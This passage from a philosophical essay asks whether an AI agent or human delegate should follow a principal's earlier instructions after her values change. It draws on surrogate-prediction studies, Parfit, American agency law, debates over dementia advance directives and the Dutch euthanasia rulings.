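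These results are fairly reassuring, and they count against assuming that illness routinely overturns what people want. But patients who die or lose capacity before the second interview drop out of such studies, and they are the ones whose instructions somebody else has to carry out. Also, even if 80% of preferences last, a delegate working from a list of ten should expect two to be out of date and won't know which. Whether doctors should follow a directive that the patient no longer agrees with is a separate question.

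### Relatives as predictors

When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a spouse or adult child. In many legal systems, the surrogate is supposed to make a substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. To test how well surrogates do this, researchers describe a medical scenario to a patient who is still competent and ask what treatment the patient would want. They separately ask the surrogate to predict the patient's answer.

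*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. On the many questions with only two possible answers, guessing would have been right about half the time.

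Proxies predict less accurately when a principal whose values are changing most needs accuracy. In *Clarifying substituted judgement*, Phillips and Wendler (2014) say that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when the scenario involves a significant change in the patient's health. They add that the stress of a real emergency probably makes surrogates even less accurate. For example, a man in the ACPAgent study, described below, said his mother had told him she wanted a quiet death, but that in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the opposite.

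These tests also score surrogates against the patient's own answer, although the patient is usually imagining an illness they have never had. A surrogate with a perfect score would therefore reproduce the patient's forecast, including any mistakes in it. If a daughter correctly predicts that her healthy father will say he would refuse dialysis, that doesn't show she knows what he would want after a year of treatment.

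### A machine trained on the patient

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative in 2014, the patient preference predictor. It would use survey data on people with similar characteristics to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) suggested in *A personalized patient preference predictor for substituted judgments in healthcare* that a language model could be adapted to a single patient, using material such as the patient's own writing and medical records. They did not test how accurate such a model would be.

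A small study has since explored what it is like to train such a proxy. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, built ACPAgent on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and invited 15 people aged 41 to 68 to four workshops. Participants told the agent which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. For each one, they first decided whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, then saw the agent's recommendation and reasons and said whether they agreed. Their feedback went into the agent's instructions for the next scenario.

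Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). In nine of those 65, however, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then switched to the agent's recommendation. The agent therefore matched participants' first choices in only 56 cases (75%). Giving everyone the more popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53 (71%). That rule has an advantage because it is derived from the same 75 answers, but the comparison suggests that the personal information added little.

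Sim and colleagues take the nine reversals as a sign that the agent's explanations influenced people. Participants may have welcomed that influence. One said the agent had given her words for feelings she couldn't express, and another complained that it was too agreeable and should have challenged him more. Whether or not they did, a participant who changes her mind after reading the agent's argument hasn't confirmed that the agent predicted her correctly.

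Even if the agent had matched every participant's first choices, the study would not have shown whether it could predict their later ones. The participants were imagining terminal illness in a workshop, and Sim and colleagues did not follow up to see what any of them wanted once ill. Nine of the 15 changed at least one of the preferences they had given the agent within a single session. One participant said her confidence in the agent would depend partly on how recently she had tested it. That is a sensible standard for any long delegation, because a proxy that matched its principal in month 1 has been tested only against the preferences she held then.

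### Why past choices mislead when values change

A proxy of this kind learns which choices a person tends to make in which situations and assumes the same pattern will hold in new ones. This works well when only the facts change. If Mara has always picked the cheapest flat within half an hour of work, an agent can make a good guess about which flat she would pick in a city she has never visited. But when her values change, the pattern itself changes. After the birth she might choose an expensive flat an hour from work because her mother lives downstairs, and the agent could not have predicted that from her earlier choices.

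More data of the same kind would make the problem worse. Every choice in the agent's first 14 months of records came from the earlier Mara, so a longer record makes the agent more confident about what the earlier Mara would do. By month 14 it might put the chance that she wants the overseas contract at 95%. That could be an excellent estimate of what she wanted when she gave the instruction and still be badly wrong about what she wants now, when she has to live with the result.

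A good overall score can hide this failure. Suppose a company's agents serve 1,000 principals, of whom 900 keep their values and 100 change. If the agents correctly predict 90% of the first group's choices and 30% of the second group's, they are right 84% of the time overall. The company could honestly advertise that figure even though its agents were wrong about most of the second group's choices. To detect the problem, it would have to score predictions for that group separately, after their values had changed.

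Evidence from other people can fill part of the gap, because some of them have already been through the change. Suppose good records show that 30% of researchers who have a child abroad want to move home within two years. A company with 1,000 such clients can then expect about 300 to need to end their leases early, and can negotiate break clauses in advance. It can't tell which 300, and Moss's objection applies if Mara belongs to a smaller group with a different rate. The 30% rate gives her agent good reason to pay a little more for a lease she can leave, but it is a weak basis for deciding on her behalf that she will stay.

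Most of the information that would show how Mara differs from the average doesn't exist until she has changed. The agent may learn more about her new values from her first choices as a mother, even small ones such as turning down a conference or asking about nurseries near her parents, than from all its earlier records, provided it doesn't dismiss those choices as exceptions to the old pattern.

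## Whether an earlier instruction binds the later person

Once Mara can speak for herself, the agent no longer has to predict what she wants. Suppose she wrote in month 1, "Sign the overseas contract if you can get one, even if I have had a child by then and tell you not to." In month 14 she is well and easy to reach, and she tells the agent to commit to the home near her family. The agent knows what she wanted in month 1 and what she wants now, but it still has to decide whether the first instruction has any authority left.

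### The case for the earlier self

The agent is working for Mara only because her earlier self asked it to. Her earlier self understood the instruction and foresaw the objection Mara is now making. She wrote the last clause to cover that objection, so the clause would be pointless if the agent dropped the instruction as soon as Mara objected.

People have good reasons to want this kind of power over themselves. Pettigrew (2021) gives an example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. Someone would most like to spend five minutes on social media, would settle for none, and least wants to spend half an hour. He knows that after five minutes he will want the half hour, and that he will regret it once he logs off. Without an app to stop him, his best plan is to stay off. If he first installs one that logs him out after five minutes, he gets what he most wanted, minus the cost of the app.

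Long projects also need steadiness. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and then losing interest. On one theory of well-being that he discusses, a person's life goes worse if its main work comes to nothing. If past wishes also count as much as present ones, he may have to keep paying into the Venice fund even though he no longer has any desire to. Parfit thinks this conclusion may embarrass the theory's defenders. Still, the idea behind it is reasonable, because fifty years of work seem to give a person a reason to continue that a week's enthusiasm doesn't.

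Other people may also have relied on the plan. A laboratory may have turned other candidates away, and a co-author may have moved her own sabbatical. They have real claims on Mara, but those claims belong to them, not to her earlier self. A promise to a co-author binds Mara because the co-author can hold her to it or release her from it. The agent owes its work to Mara, so Mara is the one who can release it. If nobody else has relied on the plan, this argument gives no reason to hold Mara to her earlier instruction.

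### The case for the later self

The later Mara will have to live in whichever home the agent chooses in month 14, with a child, for years.

Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, builds a theory on this imbalance. A person's earlier and later selves are equally entitled to live by their own principles, but the earlier one has more power because she comes first. Viganò therefore gives the later self a "right to an open present", adapted from Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future. A later self whose core principles have changed may abandon the earlier self's plans. The earlier self may still make plans. A young athlete, for example, can specialise early if she also gets enough education to do something else. By that standard, Mara did nothing wrong by aiming at a career abroad, but she went too far if she told the agent to leave her no way back.

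Most people also believe that a competent adult can cancel her own orders. Parfit illustrates this with a general who tells his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order to the contrary, then orders a retreat. The troops should retreat, because the second order comes from the same authority as the first, and nothing in the wording of the first can change that. Parfit allows exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement. A smoker who has made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes can't release the friend by begging for one. But someone of sound mind can always release whoever is committed to them. Mara's instruction looks very like the general's first order.

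A delegate cannot always follow the rule "serve the later self." Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who would prefer to be single if she married and to be married if she stayed single. Whichever the delegate arranges, she will want the other. Mara's case is easier, because she has already changed and can say what she wants.

### Parfit's young Russian

One of Parfit's own cases seems to break the rule about release. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years' time. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think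 that he has ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

The husband is sober and sane, so his wife can't treat him like the smoker. Parfit thinks she might still plausibly believe that he can't release her from her promise. On his account, a person's identity over time consists largely of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, and these can weaken. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that the man now asking is only his later self. The promise would then be like one made to someone who has since died, and nobody could release her from it.

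Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this argument is self-defeating. If the middle-aged husband is so different from the young man that he can't cancel the promise, then the inheritance is the husband's, and the young man had no right to sign it away. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. Beck adds that the wife is also about twenty years older, so her own promise may have weakened. The husband has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories, projects and traits, so he presumably keeps some right to release her.

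Beck's first objection applies to Mara, whose order fails whether or not she is the same person in month 14 as in month 1. If she is, she can withdraw it, as the general can. If she has changed so much that she can't withdraw it, then her earlier self had no right to commit the later one to a life abroad. It seems fair to reply that the earlier self was at least entitled to spend what was hers, such as savings from before the birth, but this would protect only a sum of money.

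The Russian case also appeals to readers because the land goes to peasants who need it. That accounts for much of what seems admirable in the wife's refusal, and it would be a good reason to refuse even if her husband had never asked her to promise. Suppose instead that a young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him give the estate away, then becomes a socialist in middle age. Probably fewer readers would want her to keep that promise, although the two cases have the same structure.

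In an earlier version of the story, in Parfit (1973), *Later selves and moral principles*, the young man asks his wife to regard her future husband "only as his later self". In the 1984 version he says "corrupted later self". In a note to the 1973 paper, Parfit distinguishes talk of later selves that only describes weakened connections from talk that also claims the weakening matters morally. Calling the later self "corrupted" is a moral claim that the husband would reject. Likewise, Mara can't give her instruction more authority by writing in month 1 that anyone who wants to go home isn't really her.

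### Whether a lapsed wish still counts

An old wish that isn't binding might still be a reason to act. The philosopher Richard Brandt gives the example of a man who, as a boy, wanted to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, but no longer wants to when the day comes. Hardly anyone thinks his family should arrange the ride.

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, illustrates the same problem with music. All his life, a man has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday, but a week beforehand he comes to prefer easy listening. Brandt once held that people are well off when they get what they want, but he gave up the theory because he saw no satisfactory way for it to handle changing wishes. Heathwood thinks a simple repair is to count a wish only if the person still has it when it comes true.

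Parfit explains some of these cases differently. Many wishes carry an unspoken condition. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to swim only if he still feels like it then, and the boy's wish was probably similar. Other wishes have no such condition. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. He then stopped wanting to write poetry, though he never decided that it mattered less. Even so, he says, most of us would find it hard to believe that the old wish gives him a strong reason to write poems now.

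These reactions are difficult to turn into a rule. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen considers whether past wishes should count never, always or sometimes. Valuing only the pleasure people feel when they get what they want would exclude all past wishes, but it would also exclude a father's wish that his daughters be happy whether or not he ever knows. If past wishes always count, a wish someone has given up can outweigh their current one. For example, Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but now mildly favours one. If only the strength of a wish matters, Tom should keep the house. Counting past wishes only sometimes, or giving them less weight, requires a justification, and Rønnow-Rasmussen finds none that fits the theory he is testing.

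On Bykvist's "harmony view", as Viganò summarises it, a past preference about the present counts only if the person's present preferences sustain it. The preference's age is irrelevant, so even a wish from last month doesn't count if she no longer has it. *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* gives an example in which a person rates a period of her life −5 in advance and 7 while living it. If both ratings count, the period is worth only 2. On the theory that Bykvist favours, only the rating she gives while living it counts, so it is worth 7.

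Bruckner, however, argues in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* that satisfying a desire someone no longer has still affects how well off they are. If he is right, an agent has some reason to respect an old wish when the person has become indifferent to it. Suppose Mara once cared a great deal about which journal published her last paper but now doesn't care at all. Sending it to the journal she used to prefer has no downside for her. But such a weak reason can't outweigh her clear objection to living abroad.

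Mara's career may seem too serious to compare with roller coasters and party music, which are matters of taste. An ideal rests on a judgement about what is worth wanting, so people usually think it would be a mistake to lose their ideals. In an example Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man who values risk and spontaneity expects to value security and status in twenty years. He can reasonably refuse to plan for those later values because he thinks they are worthless. Parfit concludes that a rational person gives priority to the ideals he accepts now.

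The reasoning that let Mara plan in month 1 by the ideals she held then also lets her plan in month 14, after the birth, by the ones she holds now. It would favour her old ideals only if she saw the change as a corruption, and in that case, as Parfit notes, she would still believe what she used to believe, even if she cared less. Her ideals may not have changed at all. She may think science is as important as ever and find that her concern has moved to her child, much as Parfit's moved away from poetry. His argument is about how a person should treat her own convictions, so the agent can't use it to choose between Mara's earlier and later selves and has to go by whose decision it is.

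### Self-binding instructions

Self-binding instructions rely on the exception for clouded judgement. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. Similarly, someone with bipolar disorder might write while she is well, "If I'm sleeping three hours a night and giving money away, take me to hospital, even if I say I've never felt better." She may have been through four manic episodes, lost her savings in two of them, and been thankful each time to whoever stopped her. Dutch mental health law provides for such declarations.

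Her order is persuasive because her wishes before and after an episode agree, and the contrary wish in between comes from an illness that distorts her judgement and will pass. Pettigrew's social media user also wants the same thing before he logs on and after he logs off. A delegate who overrules either of them will soon have to answer to a person who can say whether it was right. The patient can also list warning signs from past episodes, so the delegate doesn't have to work out alone what counts as being ill.

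Even these instructions carry risks. A relative might mistake ordinary anger or a good week for the start of an episode. Doctors can often treat a patient without any instruction once she has clearly lost capacity, so her instruction matters most early in an episode, when she might still pass a test of capacity and overruling her is hardest to defend. A sensible directive would therefore require someone besides the delegate to confirm the signs, and would lapse after a few weeks unless the patient renewed it.

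None of these justifications applies to Mara's order. Having a child has not clouded her judgement. Her new values may last for the rest of her life, so she may never thank the agent for ignoring them. She foresaw that she might have a child, but not what she would then care about, and she had no earlier experience of such a change to show that her later wishes would be untrustworthy. The young Russian did foresee how his values might change, but his change was also lasting, so his wife can't expect him to recover and thank her.

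With more experience, Mara could reasonably bind herself for a short time. Suppose this were her second child. After the first, she wanted to resign every day for eight weeks, but by the fourth month she was glad her employer had ignored her letter. She might now tell the agent, "Don't send any resignation I write in the first ten weeks. After that, do as I say." This instruction is based on her own experience, and it returns the decision to her after ten weeks. Similarly, if she had severe postnatal depression in month 14, the agent would have good reason to put off irreversible steps until she recovered, but the depression would not give it any more reason to sign the overseas contract.

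Some decision theorists support much stronger commitments. Under "resolute choice", a person picks the plan that is best by her present preferences and then follows it exactly. Pettigrew objects that if such a plan covered a whole life, acting on a new preference would always be irrational, and he sees no reason to give "the dead hand of the past" so much control. He also asks whether binding makes people less autonomous. It does if autonomy belongs to each self, because the later self loses an option she would have taken. If autonomy belongs to the whole person, she may still be autonomous, as long as she would largely endorse the way her life goes. The patient who is thankful after every episode meets that condition, but Mara in month 14 does not.

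### What agency law settles

American agency law reaches much the same result by a more practical route. Its standard summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, written by the American Law Institute. Courts often follow it, although it is not binding. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so its rules apply to Mara's AI agent only by analogy.

"Actual authority" is the power a principal gives an agent to act on her behalf. Under section 3.10, in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, a principal can revoke that authority "notwithstanding any agreement between principal and agent". Mara can therefore revoke her agent's authority despite the clause in which she told it to ignore her. Revoking may still break a contract. If she had promised a human agent five years' work, that agent might sue her for damages but could not go on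 signing documents in her name.

Powers that protect somebody else are an exception. Under the 2010 text of the California Civil Code's *Termination Of Agency* sections, a principal's revocation does not end a power that is "coupled with an interest in the subject of the agency". For example, a lender may hold a power to sell the borrower's van if the loan goes unpaid, and the borrower can't cancel that power the day before the sale. The exception protects a lender who relied on the arrangement, but it doesn't help an earlier self control a later one.

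If the principal hasn't revoked anything, the agent's authority depends on what she asked for. Section 2.02, in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, authorizes the acts she designated or implied and whatever is necessary or incidental to her objectives. The test is how the agent reasonably understands her wishes "when the agent determines how to act", so an agent that has learned something new since month 1 can't rely on what it reasonably believed then. The casebook uses the example of a request to fix the brakes. That request seems to cover ordering parts, but not opening a laboratory to develop new brakes.

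Section 3.09 adds that authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal "no longer would assent" to its acting for her. Authority normally also ends if she loses the capacity to act for herself, but under section 3.08 a written document, known as a durable power of attorney, can keep it in force. Section 3.08's phrase "irrevocably regardless of such loss" means only that losing capacity doesn't end the authority. A principal who still has capacity can normally revoke a durable power like any other.

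While Mara can speak, these rules settle her case. Her later self controls the decisions that are still open but can't simply undo those already made. She has told the agent not to sign, so it has no authority to do so. If it had signed the day before she told it, the contract would normally bind her. The California sections also protect an outsider who deals with an agent in good faith without knowing that the principal has revoked its authority.

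The intensive-care case is harder because both offers expire before she says anything. If she has lost capacity and left no durable power of attorney, the agent has no authority to act, and both offers lapse. If she left one, the agent can act, but the document may not specify whether to follow her old values or her new ones. If she still has capacity but can't be reached, the agent's ordinary authority continues.

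In either of the last two cases, the agent has to judge whether she would still assent to the contract. Her old instruction could not have stopped her from revoking, but it can still be evidence of what she wants now. Heathwood says that past desires are often decent indicators of present ones. If the agent knows only that the child has been born, her instruction is good evidence that she would still assent, since she expressly allowed for a birth. If the agent has also seen her turn down two conferences and ask about nurseries near her parents, the instruction is much weaker evidence. The Restatement sets no percentage at which doubt ends the agent's authority.

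Even if the agent were sure that she had changed, section 3.09 would only require it to stop. The agent would not gain authority to commit her to a home near her family, because she engaged it to build a career abroad. Paying to hold the overseas offer for three months is easier to defend, because that fee is incidental to the job she gave the agent. Paying to hold the house as well is defensible only if something she has said or done implies that she wants it.

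## Advance directives and patients who no longer share them

Doctors have long treated patients who gave instructions and then changed too much to confirm or withdraw them. In an advance directive, a competent person states how others should treat her after she loses the capacity to decide. One kind names a proxy, or surrogate, to decide for her. Another, the living will, gives instructions, such as not to prolong her life if she becomes permanently unconscious. Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued over whether such instructions keep their authority when the patient seems happy and apparently wants to live. This debate is the closest in ethics or law to Mara's problem, but nearly all the arguments for following the earlier instructions assume a loss of capacity that Mara hasn't suffered.

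### The usual order of standards

*Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by Agnieszka Jaworska, who defends one of the positions below, sets out the order in which lawyers and ethicists usually apply the standards for deciding on a patient's behalf. If the patient left a directive that covers the decision, the surrogate follows it. If she didn't, the surrogate makes a substituted judgment based on what people know of her values and past choices. If nobody knows enough for that, the surrogate decides according to the patient's best interests, meaning what would be good for her regardless of what she would have chosen.

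Suppose a man is unconscious after a stroke and can't breathe unaided. If his directive refuses a ventilator, the doctors don't use one. If he left no directive but watched his brother die on a ventilator and often said he would never accept that for himself, his daughter can refuse on his behalf. If nobody can identify him, the doctors judge whether ventilation would do him good by what a reasonable person would want, such as comfort and a chance of recovery.

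The order rests on respect for autonomy. A competent patient may refuse treatment even when refusing is bad for her, and it would be odd if she lost that right when she lost consciousness. The first two standards are ways to keep respecting her choices, and best interests is the fallback.

Lawyers developed these standards for patients in conditions such as a persistent vegetative state. Someone in that state has no present wishes or pleasures, so following her old instructions deprives her of nothing. A person with dementia can still have both. For example, a woman who prized her intellect may have written that she would rather die than live with dementia. Years later she no longer cares about her intellect, but she likes gardening and music and is fond of the people around her. The usual order still puts her directive first, although it conflicts with her present interests.

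*Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) retells the best-known example, from Ronald Dworkin's book *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student met Margo, a woman with advanced dementia, and described her as "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks readers to imagine that she had once signed a directive refusing everything except palliative care if she developed dementia.

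In *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, Vogelstein imagines a similar patient, Jane, who was proud and fiercely independent and often told her family that she didn't want to be remembered as someone who "withered away". She now has severe dementia, recognises nobody from her old life, and enjoys games and television in her nursing home. She catches an infection that will kill her unless she takes antibiotics, which would easily cure it. As the staff prepare the treatment, a nurse finds a directive in which Jane refused antibiotics in exactly this situation. By the usual order they should let her die, but many people think that would be wrong.

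### Who has authority over a contented patient

Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are in having good experiences, from critical interests, which are in the things one values actually coming about. Experiential interests end when the enjoyment does, so an adult doesn't benefit from being given the dolls she once loved. Critical interests don't depend on the person's awareness, so if a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, a friend can look after it for his sake even after he dies. Jane's wish not to end her life in dependence is a critical interest. On Dworkin's account, it is still hers because she is the same individual and can no longer form a new view of her life to replace the old one.

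He doesn't apply this to everyone who fails a test of capacity. A patient may be unable to understand a complicated choice between treatments and still run most of her life. Her earlier wishes take precedence only when she has lost "the ability to act out of genuine preference or character or conviction" altogether.

Dworkin seems right that an interest can outlast awareness of it, but that doesn't settle how much weight the interest deserves. Jaworska argues that a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, whereas the patient as she is now stands to lose her life. Someone could accept that people have both kinds of interest Dworkin describes and still give Jane the antibiotics.

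Rebecca Dresser rejects the appeal to the past more directly. She argues that a surrogate's decision can affect only the present and the future, so it should do the most good for the patient as she now is. It may be sad that Jane's old hopes went unfulfilled, but nobody can go back and fulfil them. Dworkin's sailor example is a fair reply, because some old hopes can still come true. Vogelstein finds a bigger gap in Dresser's argument. Doctors may not overrule a competent patient merely because her choice is bad for her, so if Jane's directive is still her autonomous choice, Dresser has to explain why they may overrule it.

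Vogelstein's explanation is that respecting someone's autonomy means honouring only the desires she has now. Jane has no competent desire about antibiotics, so autonomy gives no guidance and the decision should depend on her well-being. John Davis thinks former desires can still count, and replies that they seem irrelevant only because people think of ordinary cases. For example, a man who once wanted to attend every Red Sox game now prefers to spend the time with his family, and his present desire outweighs the old one. Jane has no present competent desire that could outweigh her former one. Davis may be right about Jane, and his reply matters again in Mara's case.

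Jaworska thinks Dworkin's account of autonomy conflates the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease often damages the second ability before the first. A woman in its middle stages may care deeply about her daughter but forget within minutes that she meant to phone her. Jaworska holds that such a person's values still have authority and that the surrogate should supply the practical ability she has lost. On this view, if she once wanted to die rather than depend on others but now wants to live for her daughter's visits, the surrogate should help her do so.

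This view of moderate dementia is attractive, but people can value something without seeing how pursuing it would harm them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts that patients who have never had capacity may value something that would wreck everything else they value, and that the surrogate must then protect the rest. The same could happen in dementia. A grandmother who insists on walking to a school at midnight to collect her children is acting on a real value, and her carers should still stop her. So a patient's ability to value gives their wishes strong weight, but it doesn't make every wish decisive. The view also helps little with Jane, who may have no values of this kind left.

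Seana Shiffrin requires even less of the patient. She thinks a central point of autonomy is control over one's own experience, so anyone who can make choices and show a will has something worth protecting. A patient who pushes away one dish and reaches for another is exercising that control. Dworkin's defenders answer that acting on a conviction matters far more than having a preference, so a lifelong conviction should not give way to a momentary dislike. Shiffrin's view also gives less support for keeping a patient alive than it first appears to. If Jane pulls away from the needle, her will opposes the treatment that would let her go on enjoying her life.

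Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock consider a more extreme possibility, in which dementia changes someone so much that the earlier individual no longer exists. If the one who remains is still a person, she has a person's rights, and nobody else may run her affairs. If she is no longer a person in the philosophical sense, which requires capacities such as self-awareness, they think the earlier individual keeps "something like a property right" over her successor, much as people have a say over their own corpses. But unlike a corpse, Jane can still enjoy things. A 2018 post on a BMJ blog introduces a later version, in which the right comes from having once occupied the same body. It faces much the same difficulty, since a former occupant's claim is weaker while a conscious being is still using the body.

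Jeff McMahan thinks the same individual survives severe dementia, but that her reasons for concern about herself weaken. He argues that the special concern people normally have for their own futures should be proportional to their psychological connections to those futures, and severe dementia leaves few such connections. McMahan still sides with the earlier self, although this might seem to free the present patient from the past. His reasons are that the earlier self's interests belong to the longer, more rational and more unified part of the life, and that he doubts a severely demented patient has a strong interest in living on. Many people who have met someone like Margo would reject that last claim, and without it his argument covers only the cases in which the present patient has little to lose.

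Walsh's recent paper, *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, brings this debate close to Paul's. Walsh argues that dementia transforms how people think, so philosophers are wrong to give decisive weight to the preferences people had before it. She adds that clinicians already tend to go by what patients want now. Her argument is strong against a directive based on a mistaken prediction that life with dementia would be miserable, but weaker in Jane's case, because Jane objected to becoming a dependent person however pleasant it might feel.

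### A written request in The Hague

These questions have come up in court. In April 2016, a geriatrician at a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease, based on a written request. Buijsen describes the case in detail in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*.

Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands unless a doctor performs it, reports it and meets six legal conditions. Among other things, the doctor must be satisfied that the patient made a voluntary and well-considered request and is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Under an act that took effect in 2002, a written request can replace a spoken one if the patient can no longer express her will. The other conditions then apply "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), but the act doesn't specify what those changes are.

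The woman's mother had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia, and she was determined to avoid the same fate. Soon after her own diagnosis, she wrote a directive requesting euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was "still somewhat competent". In January 2015 she changed this to "when I consider the time right for such". She told her family doctor several times that she would want euthanasia if she had to enter a nursing home. At home she often said that she wanted to die, always adding "but not now".

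After she moved into the nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician to act on the directive. One doctor who saw her there found her cheerful, though she had worse periods and missed her husband. When the geriatrician asked whether she wanted to die, she replied several times that it wasn't bad enough yet. The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors and decided to go ahead. To keep the woman from resisting, she put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. While the geriatrician was injecting the first drug, the woman woke and tried to sit up, and her family helped hold her down until the geriatrician had finished.

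The regional committee that reviews such deaths accepted that the doctor could have believed the woman was suffering unbearably. But it found that the two versions of the directive conflicted and that neither clearly replaced a spoken request. It also thought the doctor should have stopped when her patient resisted. A disciplinary board reprimanded the doctor, and a higher board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Prosecutors then charged her with ending a life on request or, failing that, with murder, although they asked the court not to punish her. This was the first such prosecution since the act came into force.

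The District Court of The Hague ruled that the doctor had acted with due care. The judges reasoned that if the patient had wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the moment herself, her directive would have been merely notice of a later request. They also held that the doctor had no duty to ask a patient in her condition whether she wanted to live or die.

On April 21, 2020, the Supreme Court upheld that decision and, in a separate ruling, quashed the disciplinary warning. According to the court's English summary (Supreme Court of the Netherlands, 2020), a written request must specifically ask for euthanasia in advanced dementia. The doctor may interpret the request using other evidence of the patient's intentions, not just its wording. The patient must be suffering unbearably, and the doctor can't act on the request if what she says or does shows that her condition isn't the one she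 had in mind when she wrote the request. The court also allowed a doctor to sedate a patient beforehand if she might behave unpredictably.

Buijsen thinks the court may have reached an acceptable result but failed to justify it. The judges relied on parliamentary debates from about 20 years earlier and never mentioned the rights to life and private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. He also points out that the phrase "no longer capable of expressing her will", read literally, fits only someone in a deep coma. The woman in The Hague was plainly expressing something when she answered "not now". The disagreement over that phrase closely resembles the one between Dworkin and Shiffrin, since each side has a different idea of what a will is.

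### Dutch guidance since the ruling

In November 2020 the review committees relaxed their guidance for doctors, as DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020) reported. By July 2021 they were reviewing the new text after criticism from the prosecution service, according to NRC's *Code voor euthanasie bij dementie opnieuw bekeken* (2021).

The current version, the *EuthanasieCode* (2026) of the RTE (the committees' Dutch initials), treats a patient's contrary words and behaviour differently depending on when they occur. If she shows reluctance while she can still express her will about euthanasia, the doctor may treat that as withdrawing or changing the request, and euthanasia can't go ahead. Reluctance she shows after losing that ability no longer cancels the request, but it can show that she isn't in the situation she foresaw, especially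 if it is clear or consistent. In that case too, the doctor must not proceed.

The code also requires the doctor to be able to conclude, from the patient's condition and consistent behaviour, that she is suffering unbearably now. It isn't enough that she once wrote that she would find life in a nursing home unbearable and now lives in one. The doctor must also try to communicate with her about the plan, though not to ask whether she currently wants to live or die. No doctor has to agree to perform euthanasia.

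A contented patient therefore can't lawfully receive euthanasia in the Netherlands, whatever she once wrote. Expertisecentrum Euthanasie's *2025 in beeld* (2026) describes a nursing-home doctor whose patient's children were pressing for euthanasia, arguing that their mother had a directive and had never wanted to live like this. The doctor saw her lying comfortably in bed with no sign of current suffering, and the centre's consultant supported the decision to refuse. Jane's case differs somewhat because her directive refuses treatment and doesn't ask anyone to end her life, so the requirement of present suffering for euthanasia doesn't settle whether a nurse must withhold antibiotics.

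Under the Dutch rule, the doctor can act only if the earlier self requested it and the present self is suffering. Neither self has full authority, so the rule differs from choosing between them or adding up their interests. It suits an irreversible act because doubt about either condition is enough to stop it.

In practice, doctors rarely act on these requests. The RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025* counts 499 reports of euthanasia for dementia in 2025, and in 492 of them the patient was still competent to ask. The committees judged only 11 cases that year in which a written request had replaced a spoken one. Many doctors object on principle. A member of the Dutch lower house quoted a manifesto in which some 450 doctors refused to give a lethal injection to someone who couldn't confirm that she wanted to die.

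Refusals of this kind harm the earlier self. In neighbouring Belgium, supporters of a wider law argue that people with dementia now ask for euthanasia too early because they can't get it once they lose capacity. Van Cauter (2026), in *Wie de euthanasie-arts elke beoordeling van het lijden ontneemt, herleidt hem tot*, opposes the change and stresses the difference between the present person and the one who wrote the directive. But the supporters' concern doesn't depend on any theory of the self, since someone who can't trust others to carry out her instructions later may give up good months of life to be sure of the outcome.

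### What happens to the argument when capacity remains

In month 14, Mara can read the overseas contract, explain what it commits her to and give reasons for turning it down. She is autonomous by Dworkin's test because she acts from conviction and has formed a new view of her life to replace the old one, which Jane can't do. Buchanan and Brock's property right doesn't apply, since Mara is still a person. McMahan also lets a person's present interests control how others treat her, however weak her connection to the past. Jaworska, Shiffrin and Dresser would side with the later Mara.

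Even Davis offers little support for following Mara's earlier wishes. He defends former desires in cases where no competent present desire conflicts with them, and Mara's present desire is competent and does conflict. The theorists who disagree about Jane therefore seem to agree about Mara, and the arguments that make directives binding in dementia can't justify signing the contract over her objection. Anyone who wants to bind her to her earlier wishes needs another argument, such as the ones about promises and illness in psychiatric self-binding.

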